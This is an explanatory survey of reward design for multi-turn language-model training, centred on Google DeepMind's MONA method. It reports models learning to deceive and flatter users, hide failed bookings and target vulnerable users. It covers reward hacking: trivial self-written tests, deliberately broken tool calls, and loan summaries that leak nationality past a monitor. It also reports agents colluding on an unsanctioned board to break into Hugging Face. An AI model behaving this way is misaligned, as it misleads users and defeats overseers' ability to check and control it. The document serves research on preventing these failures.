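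In the Lisbon example, the user supplies details when asked (+1), challenges a bad guess (−1), and confirms the same bad guess when it comes with flattery (+1). Only asking leads to a correct booking. The first segment's credit is 1.77 for asking, −0.35 for flattering and −1.41 for guessing. Asking and flattering would have tied on the user's reactions alone, so the difference between them comes from the database check.

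Zhao and colleagues compared this with training on the outcome alone, using the same simulated user. The average success rate over nine customer-service tests rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. Two telecom tests account for about two thirds of the gain in the smaller model and nearly all of it in the larger. In those tests, the user carries out steps on a phone and reports what happened, so the next message shows whether the agent's last instruction worked. In one run with the smaller model, moving each reaction to the neighbouring segment or randomizing its sign removed the gain.

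The reaction labels came from the simulator, which privately recorded what the simulated user was doing at each turn. Nobody has yet tested the method with real users. An agent that gave real users correct but unwelcome advice could lose credit when they challenged it.

Most of these results rely on a later reward that flattery can hardly change, such as a working program or a correct database entry. They support crediting a reply for such outcomes, but not crediting it for the user's later mood. In some of the environments, the task is to influence the other person. In one of Lang and colleagues' experiments, a car dealer's reward is the sale price, and one of Qian and colleagues' environments rewards the model for changing the user's mind. In both cases, the designers intended a control incentive over the other person's decisions.

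### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the user's own rating is the reward. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training. Each round of their training worked as follows:

1. The model holds conversations that begin from openings written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There were about 128,000 openings in all.
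2. A language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program ranks the conversations by their ratings. The top sixteenth stand in for a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth for a thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, makes every reply in the top conversations more probable and every reply in the bottom ones less probable.

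The ranking used the sum of the ratings according to one appendix and the average according to another, but both give the same ranking for conversations of equal length. Either way, each reply in a two-turn conversation gets credit for both replies' ratings.

| Environment | Turns | What the model learned | When the higher rating comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | to encourage harmful wishes | same turn |
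| Political questions | 1 | to agree with even extreme views | same turn |
| Booking assistance | 2 | to hide a failed booking, or talk the user out of it | mostly the same turn |
| Action advice | 2 | to push hesitant users into risky acts | after the user has acted |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. One trained version told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets was a clever plan. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviours.

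Single-turn reward would have removed only some of these incentives. The therapy and political conversations had one turn, so there was no later credit to block. A false claim that a booking went through earns a high rating immediately, because the user can't see the error. In action advice, however, the model might persuade an undecided user to try gambling, and the simulated user then enjoys it and rates the next reply higher. With single-turn reward, the persuasive reply would get no credit for that later rating. This is an inference from the design, because Williams and colleagues didn't train a version with the credit cut between turns. They also concede that their assumption about users enjoying harmful acts is unrealistic.

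They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation over long conversations to become more effective as methods improve.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Real users of a therapy chatbot would often give a low rating to a reply that encouraged an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. Some, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them and still gave the others appropriate advice. This earns the highest possible reward, since treating the 2% differently doesn't reduce the reward from everyone else.

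The model could identify these users without an explicit description. In one variant, gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this preference to tell them apart. In a harder variant with only faint clues, it had difficulty distinguishing users in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn ones. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, it had to identify them from how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% with the others, in a population split evenly between them.

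Here a second turn helped the model by giving it more information, and single-turn reward wouldn't prevent that. A model trained with single-turn reward could still exploit a weakness the user had already revealed. It would only lack an incentive to ask a probing question on one turn to exploit the answer on the next.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, then trained on the rest. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to raise doubts about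 the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York, so that the user would drop the request. The filter's instructions explicitly classed hiding a booking error from the user as deceptive, but it often missed this subtler form. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still produced a harmful model.

Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem. Scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often stayed about the same after the harmful training. When 2% of users were gullible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores but didn't fix the behaviour.

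### Why single-turn reward leaves sycophancy in place

Suppose a user has written a weak business plan and would rate praise 0.8 and honest criticism 0.5. Myopic optimization trains the model to praise the plan, because praise earns 0.3 more on the same turn. Freezing the user's current standards doesn't help, since the user already rates praise higher by those standards. Decoupling the rated reply from the sent one doesn't help either if the user has to read the praise in order to rate it. All of these schemes keep the direct term, which creates the incentive to praise.

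Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming rather than tampering, because the model exploits an existing flaw in how people rate replies. Single-turn reward gives the model no credit for making a user more receptive to praise later, but it still rewards praising a user who is already receptive.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

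The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It describes training as giving the model a prompt, rating its response and making highly rated responses more likely. Training as described doesn't require credit for later turns, and the sycophancy can be explained without it. However, OpenAI's account is a preliminary assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved memory and newer data.

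In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That could help if people regret the flattery later. But if this means rewarding replies for how satisfied the user is weeks later, it also rewards everything that makes a user easier to satisfy, including dependence on the assistant. In the Lisbon example, adding the later ratings made flattery the best first reply.

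### Choosing which model to release

User reactions affect which chat models are released as well as how they are trained. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing it with the current model. For the GPT-4o update, the offline tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

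The company lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among its A/B test measures. It doesn't mention retention, the share of users who come back, but many companies could measure it in the same tests. Retention depends on all the conversations a user has had, so choosing models by retention can reward effects of a reply that single-turn training left out, as other kinds of outer-loop selection do.

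Suppose two candidates have both gone through single-turn training. Version A's replies have an average rating of 0.60, and on any day there is a 50% chance that its user will return the next day. Version B tends to end its replies with a hint that it will reveal something more interesting tomorrow. This slightly annoys users, so its average rating is 0.58, but the chance that a user will return the next day is 60%.

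| | Average rating | Chance of returning | Expected days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.60 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Version B | 0.58 | 60% | 2.5 |

Single-turn training discourages the hints, and comparing average ratings would favour A. Comparing retention would favour B, even though no update credited a hint with bringing a user back. Retention would also have favoured B if users had come back because B's advice worked.

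Such tests exert weak selection pressure because there are few candidates and long intervals between releases, but they could still preserve a habit that training produced by accident. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its account. It also says it often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, so there are more opportunities for selection than the number of releases suggests.

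### Training on live users at Cursor

Cursor trains its programming model Composer in a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company gives users a version of the model and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, checks the new version on test suites for any serious loss of ability, and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens. The short cycle keeps the data nearly on-policy, and training on real users' reactions avoids the errors that come from simulating users.

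Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. The first two measures are more informative than a thumbs-up because they depend on what the user did after seeing the edit. Cursor's post doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error.

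The loop also produced two reward hacks. The training program initially discarded every example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of +1 and a failed one −1. An attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ then has an expected reward of $2s - 1$. A discarded example contributes 0, so a broken call is better whenever $s$ is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

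In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward encouraged more questions than that. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function.

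Wu and colleagues set out to solve the opposite problem, in which single-turn reward gives a model too little reason to ask questions. Both problems can arise when a question gets no credit or blame for what follows. The model asks too seldom if answers usually earn more immediate reward than questions, as in the Lisbon example, and too often if only answers can be penalized. Credit for the finished task could correct both errors, since a useful question leads to better code and a needless one only delays it.

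Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is less likely to go unnoticed with real users, because they notice when their work isn't done. Users' checking works best when they can see the failure, as with missing code, and less well when they can't, as with the booking errors that Williams and colleagues' model hid. At the time of the post, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours between messages, so that users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. It is also looking into versions of the model for particular organizations. Training on a narrower group could fit the model more closely to that group's needs, but also to the mistakes its members make when judging code.

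### Rating a reply after its consequences

Multi-turn reward still misses harm that appears after the conversation ends. A traveller told that a failed booking succeeded may discover the truth only at the airport. *RLHS* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what would happen after a reply and the evaluator sees the simulation before giving a rating. This remedy is the opposite of single-turn reward, which keeps later consequences out of the rating.

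In the booking case, the ratings might be as follows.

| Reply after a failed booking | Rating at once | Rating after the simulated trip |
|---|---|---|
| "Your flight is booked" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "The booking failed" | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Training favours the lie by 0.6 with immediate ratings and the truth by 0.5 with hindsight ratings. The update can still be single-turn, because each reply gets one rating and no later reply shares the credit.

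*RLHS* tested the method on three tasks in which a model acts as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Users ended up significantly better off than with standard RLHF on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. Some evidence also suggested that the benefit carried over from one task to another. But the simulation has to include the consequence that matters. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple query to the simulator may miss long chains of cause and effect, and suggests simulations that adapt to the situation.

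When ratings depend on outcomes, the model also has an incentive to produce whatever looks good in the simulation. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a risky investment will succeed, training reinforces the advice to make it. Some later proposals avoid this by making approval independent of outcomes.

Hindsight protects people best from replies that mislead them about facts, because the simulated outcome exposes the error. It protects them less from replies that change what they want. For example, if Carroll and colleagues' Bob evaluates a reply after it has converted him to conspiracy theories, he will rate it highly.

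## Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a group at Google DeepMind proposed the reverse of hindsight feedback. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep outcomes out of the rating, give the agent credit for one step at a time, and rely on the overseer to judge how useful each step will be later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The idea goes back to Christiano's approval-directed agents, and decoupled approval had already tested a version of it in simulated worlds. The 2025 paper tries it on language models and examines which kinds of approval are safe. (Its lead author, Sebastian Farquhar, also led the 2022 work on path-specific objectives.)

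Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward. That stops working once a system finds strategies that its overseers don't recognize as bad. Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into single-step and multi-step kinds, and try to remove the multi-step kind, which they consider harder to detect. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when an assistant praises a weak business plan. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return through several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not enough alone. For example, an agent might cover a camera so that it can cheat unseen later.

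### The objective and the theorem

In state $s_t$, an agent trained with MONA learns to choose the action

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\,\right].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. Ordinary RL uses the sum of all later rewards in place of $r^A$. In practice, one rating can cover both terms. The training program needs only a small change. It collects whole episodes as usual, cuts each into one-step episodes, adds the approval, and runs a standard policy-gradient algorithm on the one-step episodes.

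The paper's theorem shows that an agent choosing an action under MONA can have a control incentive only over the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, whereas under ordinary RL it can have one over every later state and reward. The proof applies the path criterion for causal influence diagrams. Under MONA, the objective for an action excludes later rewards, and no arrow in the diagram runs from a later state back to the approval.

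The theorem depends on the overseer rating an action without looking at its results. If approval used the observed results, an arrow from a later state to the approval would restore the path. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer during rating, for example by making a useless step sound promising.

Approval can draw on the agent's own explanation, a language model's assessment or thousands of hours of research into an action's likely effects. It can't include step scores calculated from whether the final answer was right, which is a common way to produce such scores automatically. Scoring each step also isn't enough if the agent is still trained on the total reward, because it can gain by using one step to set up another. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that "process supervision" now usually means this kind of training.

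If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA's short-sighted agent learns a policy that is optimal over the whole episode. If the approval equals the future reward that some expert would earn by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, an expert who always gives plain help may still foresee the benefit of a lesson in describing problems clearly, in which case the agent gives the lesson and does better than the expert.

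Both results concern the reward the designers measure, which may not be what they want. When that reward is the user's rating, a model can score as well by flattering the user as by teaching them.

### Writing tests and judging loans

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. To isolate the effect of short-sighted training, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary RL and MONA the same rewards. The reward for the second step also counted toward the first under ordinary RL but not under MONA, where the score for the first step served as the approval.

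In the coding task, the agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which it submits to its own tests. This stands in for work that developers can't fully check themselves, so that they depend on the agent for part of the evaluation. The steps are as follows:

1. The agent reads the problem and writes the tests.
2. A second copy of Gemini scores the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how much of the problem they cover.
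3. The agent writes the program.
4. The program earns a score equal to the share of tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counts one tenth as much.

Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's programs pass 70% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Without the length penalty, the credit for the first step is as follows.

| Tests | Weighted test score | Program's score | Credit under ordinary RL | Credit under MONA |
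|---|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

The real agents behaved much like this. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary RL scored higher on the agents' own tests, and MONA scored higher on good tests that the agents never saw.

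The model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, so the researchers had to handicap it by calling it a bad programmer in the prompt. They suspect the prompt affected what it explored.

Filan objected that a scorer that looks only at correctness would rate trivial but correct tests as highly as thorough ones, so short-sighted training wouldn't favour either. Lindner agreed that the scores would be about equal, but he expected the model's initial habits to keep it writing reasonable tests. He also thinks the scorer slightly favoured thorough tests without being told to, which he regards as realistic because a human rater would find ten copies of one test odd. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result is therefore partly due to a first-step score that favoured thorough tests, although the same score didn't prevent the hack under ordinary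 RL.

In the loan task, the agent summarizes an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini, penalizes any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent earns 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ if it ignores nationality.

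The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it passed on applicants' nationalities without the monitor noticing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed the same. They ran each method five times.

A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, and the researchers designed both tasks to encourage such a hack. Lindner concedes that nobody would build a coding agent this way. The group had started with more realistic settings, but at the time it could hardly get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

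### Blocking a camera

For longer episodes, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on an idea Armstrong proposed in 2015. The agent moves around a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that doesn't interfere with the camera earns a little under 1. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can then get both boxes into the hole. Even if this takes thirty more steps, the second box adds 1 to the reward and the extra steps subtract only 0.3.

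The approval came from a policy that the researchers had trained to push in only one box. They scored each action by the policy's expected future reward after that action. Blocking the camera didn't bring the policy closer to its goal, so it earned no approval, and an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in a single box.

The researchers then lengthened the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent optimizes, towards the full 50. As they did, the agent eventually began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the trick took few steps. The researchers also added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. With a lot of noise, agents with short horizons failed at the task and those with long horizons blocked the camera, but agents with intermediate horizons still behaved well. Lindner said he had expected noise to do more harm. Filan pointed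 out that human errors are rarely random, and Lindner agreed that systematic errors are more worrying, especially any that happen to favour the first step of a hack.

Without any approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons stayed safe. Designers can't choose a safe horizon this way in practice, because they don't know how many steps an undiscovered hack would take.

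In another test, the researchers started a neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed that behavior. So MONA both keeps an agent from discovering the trick and stops rewarding the trick if the agent already knows it.

A longer horizon usually means more reward and more risk, but not always. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths with these rewards.

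| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, and one that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again. In the same way, a short-sighted agent could start on a long hack because the first step happens to be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that short horizons rule out long hacks because of this possibility. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, since few harmful plans should look best at every step.

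### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer will find it hard to predict an action's later effects. An obvious shortcut is to let a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changes, finish the task after the action, and to use the resulting reward as the approval. Because the frozen copy isn't the agent's future self, one might expect the agent to have nothing to collude with.

The researchers tried this on the loan task. After each summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Multi-step reward hacking came back, as the agent learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality to the frozen model, and its decisions again changed when the researchers changed the nationality.

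Suppose the frozen model makes the rewarded decision 70% of the time when given a neutral summary, for an average reward of 0.4, and 90% of the time when given a summary that conveys nationality, for an average of 0.8. Even an agent that optimizes a single step will learn to write the second kind. The frozen model only has to respond to the summary in a way that raises the reward, and doesn't need to understand the scheme or gain from it.

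The approval in Camera Dropbox also came from a fixed policy's expected reward, but hacking didn't return there because that policy would never have pushed in a second box. The frozen loan model, however, completed the hack without being trained to. Approval from a stand-in policy therefore protects only against hacks that the stand-in wouldn't complete, and designers who could be sure of that for every hack would have little need for the method.

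(The result also bears on whether the loan hack really took two steps. Early in ordinary RL, the agent's summaries worked about as well on a frozen model as on the agent itself, which suggests that it was exploiting the model's existing habits. Later it did better with its own decisions, so by then the two steps depended on each other.)

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, from the safest to the least safe.

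| Source of approval | What the agent can gain approval for |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | steps that would help the overseer do the task |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | steps whose benefit the overseer can see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | also hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't understand |
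| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | also hacks that the overseer completes without realizing it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | everything that ordinary RL rewards |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. The third shows that approval can depend on outcomes that haven't happened yet. If traders in a market noticed nationality in a loan summary, they would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was good. Filan concluded from such cases that an overseer does no harm if they can't see that a step leads to high reward, or if they see how it leads there and object. The danger is an overseer who foresees the good result but not the bad means. Lindner thinks this combination is rare in a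 person who works through the consequences, and more likely in a market.

By this standard, some multi-turn methods for chat models are risky. Wu and colleagues, for instance, used simulated conversations in which a reply earns credit for anything that sways the simulated user.

### A reproduction with a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, the independent researcher Heath checked the gridworld results and replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Heath took the first two rows of the table below from data the DeepMind group had released, so these rows confirm what the group reported but don't repeat its training runs. The last row is Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

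| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers. One predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted how likely it was to lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

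Heath warns against taking the 0% as proof of safety. An agent that fails at nearly everything can't cheat either, and the overseer may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could produce a competent agent, a cheating one or neither. The second classifier also needed examples that someone had already labelled as hacks. MONA's main attraction is that it's supposed to work when nobody can recognize the hack, which can't be tested with this overseer.

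### Can an overseer be fooled in advance?

Richard Ngo had already criticized the approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). An overseer who approves of an action for its later effects has to imagine those effects, and if the real outcome would fool the overseer, the imagined one can too. Filan described Ngo's example roughly as follows: an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph. The overseer foresees that the book will sell well, but not that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer therefore approves, and short-sighted training rewards the AI for the first step of a long manipulation.

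Lindner accepts that such a policy could score best under approval, but doubts that training would find it. Training moves a model in small steps, and each step towards the manipulation would have to look better to the overseer than the honest alternative. A planner that already aimed to manipulate could make that happen, but MONA gives a model no incentive to become one.

Filan answered with a case that needs only small steps. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer predicts giving it a thumbs-up after trying it and so approves it now, and the next version is a little stronger. Lindner had no argument that ruled this out. He said that the overseer had let the outcome influence the approval by treating a future thumbs-up as good in itself.

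Another reply, from the 2020 debate, is that small mistakes in approval are less likely to end in catastrophe than small flaws in a simple reward. A reward such as one point for every berry collected can favour extreme plans, because nearly any large goal is easier to reach with more power. A person asked to approve each action would object to a step towards seizing power, even if it meant more berries, provided they could recognise the step for what it was.

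Ngo also argued that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. A trained model may have goals that differ from its reward, and it can plan for them within a single step. In a companion post, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede this. An agent might reason about its own situation and choose one action that commits its future selves to a course it prefers. Training wouldn't reward this, but an agent that training selects for other reasons might do it anyway.

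### The size of a step

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that checked for each expected input and returned the memorized answer. A separate penalty for long programs kept this from increasing their reward.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch and usually do less damage, because an agent with only one step has fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation and can't gradually lead the overseer into situations that no human has seen. This seems right for tampering with sensors or tests but less convincing for persuasion, since the sycophantic GPT-4o update got through OpenAI's release tests even though the flattery was visible in each reply.

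The argument also depends on how much an agent can do in a step. If one step is a whole day's work, the agent may be able to carry out the entire hack within it. The paper advises keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. Lindner suggests letting a research agent work for an hour instead of a day and then rating its approach. A more capable agent can do more in the same hour, so steps may have to shrink as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this could be a severe restriction for strongly superhuman systems.

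For an agent that operates a computer, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, suggested making each step perhaps a hundred clicks or similar actions long. To prevent silly mistakes, he would also show the overseer the immediate result of each step. This slightly relaxes the rule against using observed outcomes, but the theorem already allows an incentive over the immediate result.

Long tasks need more ratings than people can give. One commenter on the post proposed having two models debate which of two possible next steps is better, while a third model, trained to imitate human raters, judges the debate. The raters would mark down any step they couldn't follow, even a correct one.

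### What the agent can't discover

With that last instruction, an agent earns approval only for steps that make sense to its overseer, so it won't learn brilliant strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to expert commentators but turned out to be excellent. They think an agent trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to learn that move.

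Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators soon began to see the point, so a panel of strong players might have approved it. Some of the opening moves that Go programs have discovered would be harder to approve, because they look bad until a player has followed them for ten moves. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from another program that plays like a good amateur, and measuring how much stronger the first becomes than the second.

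The hope that the agent would surpass its overseer rests on judging often being easier than inventing. Lindner says he can often recognize a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of. The loan task offers slight support, since the agent ended up better than the model it started from, which was also the monitor. But much of the improvement came from rewards for correct decisions, which no overseer had to judge.

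MONA should nearly always score lower than ordinary RL on the reward that designers measure, because it doesn't maximize the total. In the coding task, it scored lower even though it was actually better. Developers can see this only if they have a trustworthy measure that they kept out of training, and they may not have one for the tasks Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for.

### Current systems and the Hugging Face attack

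Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems. They advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it, which they expected to be possible before it caused catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable, because training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. With ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code until the scanner misses it, whereas MONA rewards compressing the code only if the overseer sees some benefit in it.

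Neither the paper nor the post mentions a product trained with MONA. When a commenter asked why companies weren't using it, Shah declined to speculate about them, but said that there was little serious reward hacking at the time and that MONA would often lower the measured reward. He added that the core team had moved on to other work. The closest method in wide use is single-turn training of chat models, which Lindner calls "kind of MONA already". The harder case is an agent that takes many steps towards a result that a program can check, where the temptation to train on the final result is strongest.

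In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

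This weakens the case for waiting, because agents now seek information about how they are scored over many steps and outside the systems they are allowed to use. Monitoring also didn't stop them in time. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) says that the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and that OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

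But the incident isn't evidence that MONA works. A test of already trained agents can't show by itself whether their interest in the scorer came from credit for later rewards, from single-step rewards, or from a general habit of investigating obstacles. Finding out would require training similar agents with and without credit for later rewards and giving them the same test. An overseer could also have recognized the break-in as wrong without any foresight, so a reliable check on single actions might have stopped it whatever the training method. MONA would matter more for the preparations. A note left for other agents on a shared board looks harmless, and under MONA it would earn only the approval it got when the agent wrote it, however useful it later proved.

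There is almost no evidence on whether MONA prevents agents from cooperating with each other. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected agents trained with ordinary RL to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. They expected MONA, which gave credit only within a single auction, to keep the agents competing. The agents trained with ordinary RL tried several ways of signalling their limits to each other, including one hidden in the bids, but never settled into cooperation. Agents trained with either method ended up bidding up to their limits, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents cooperation.
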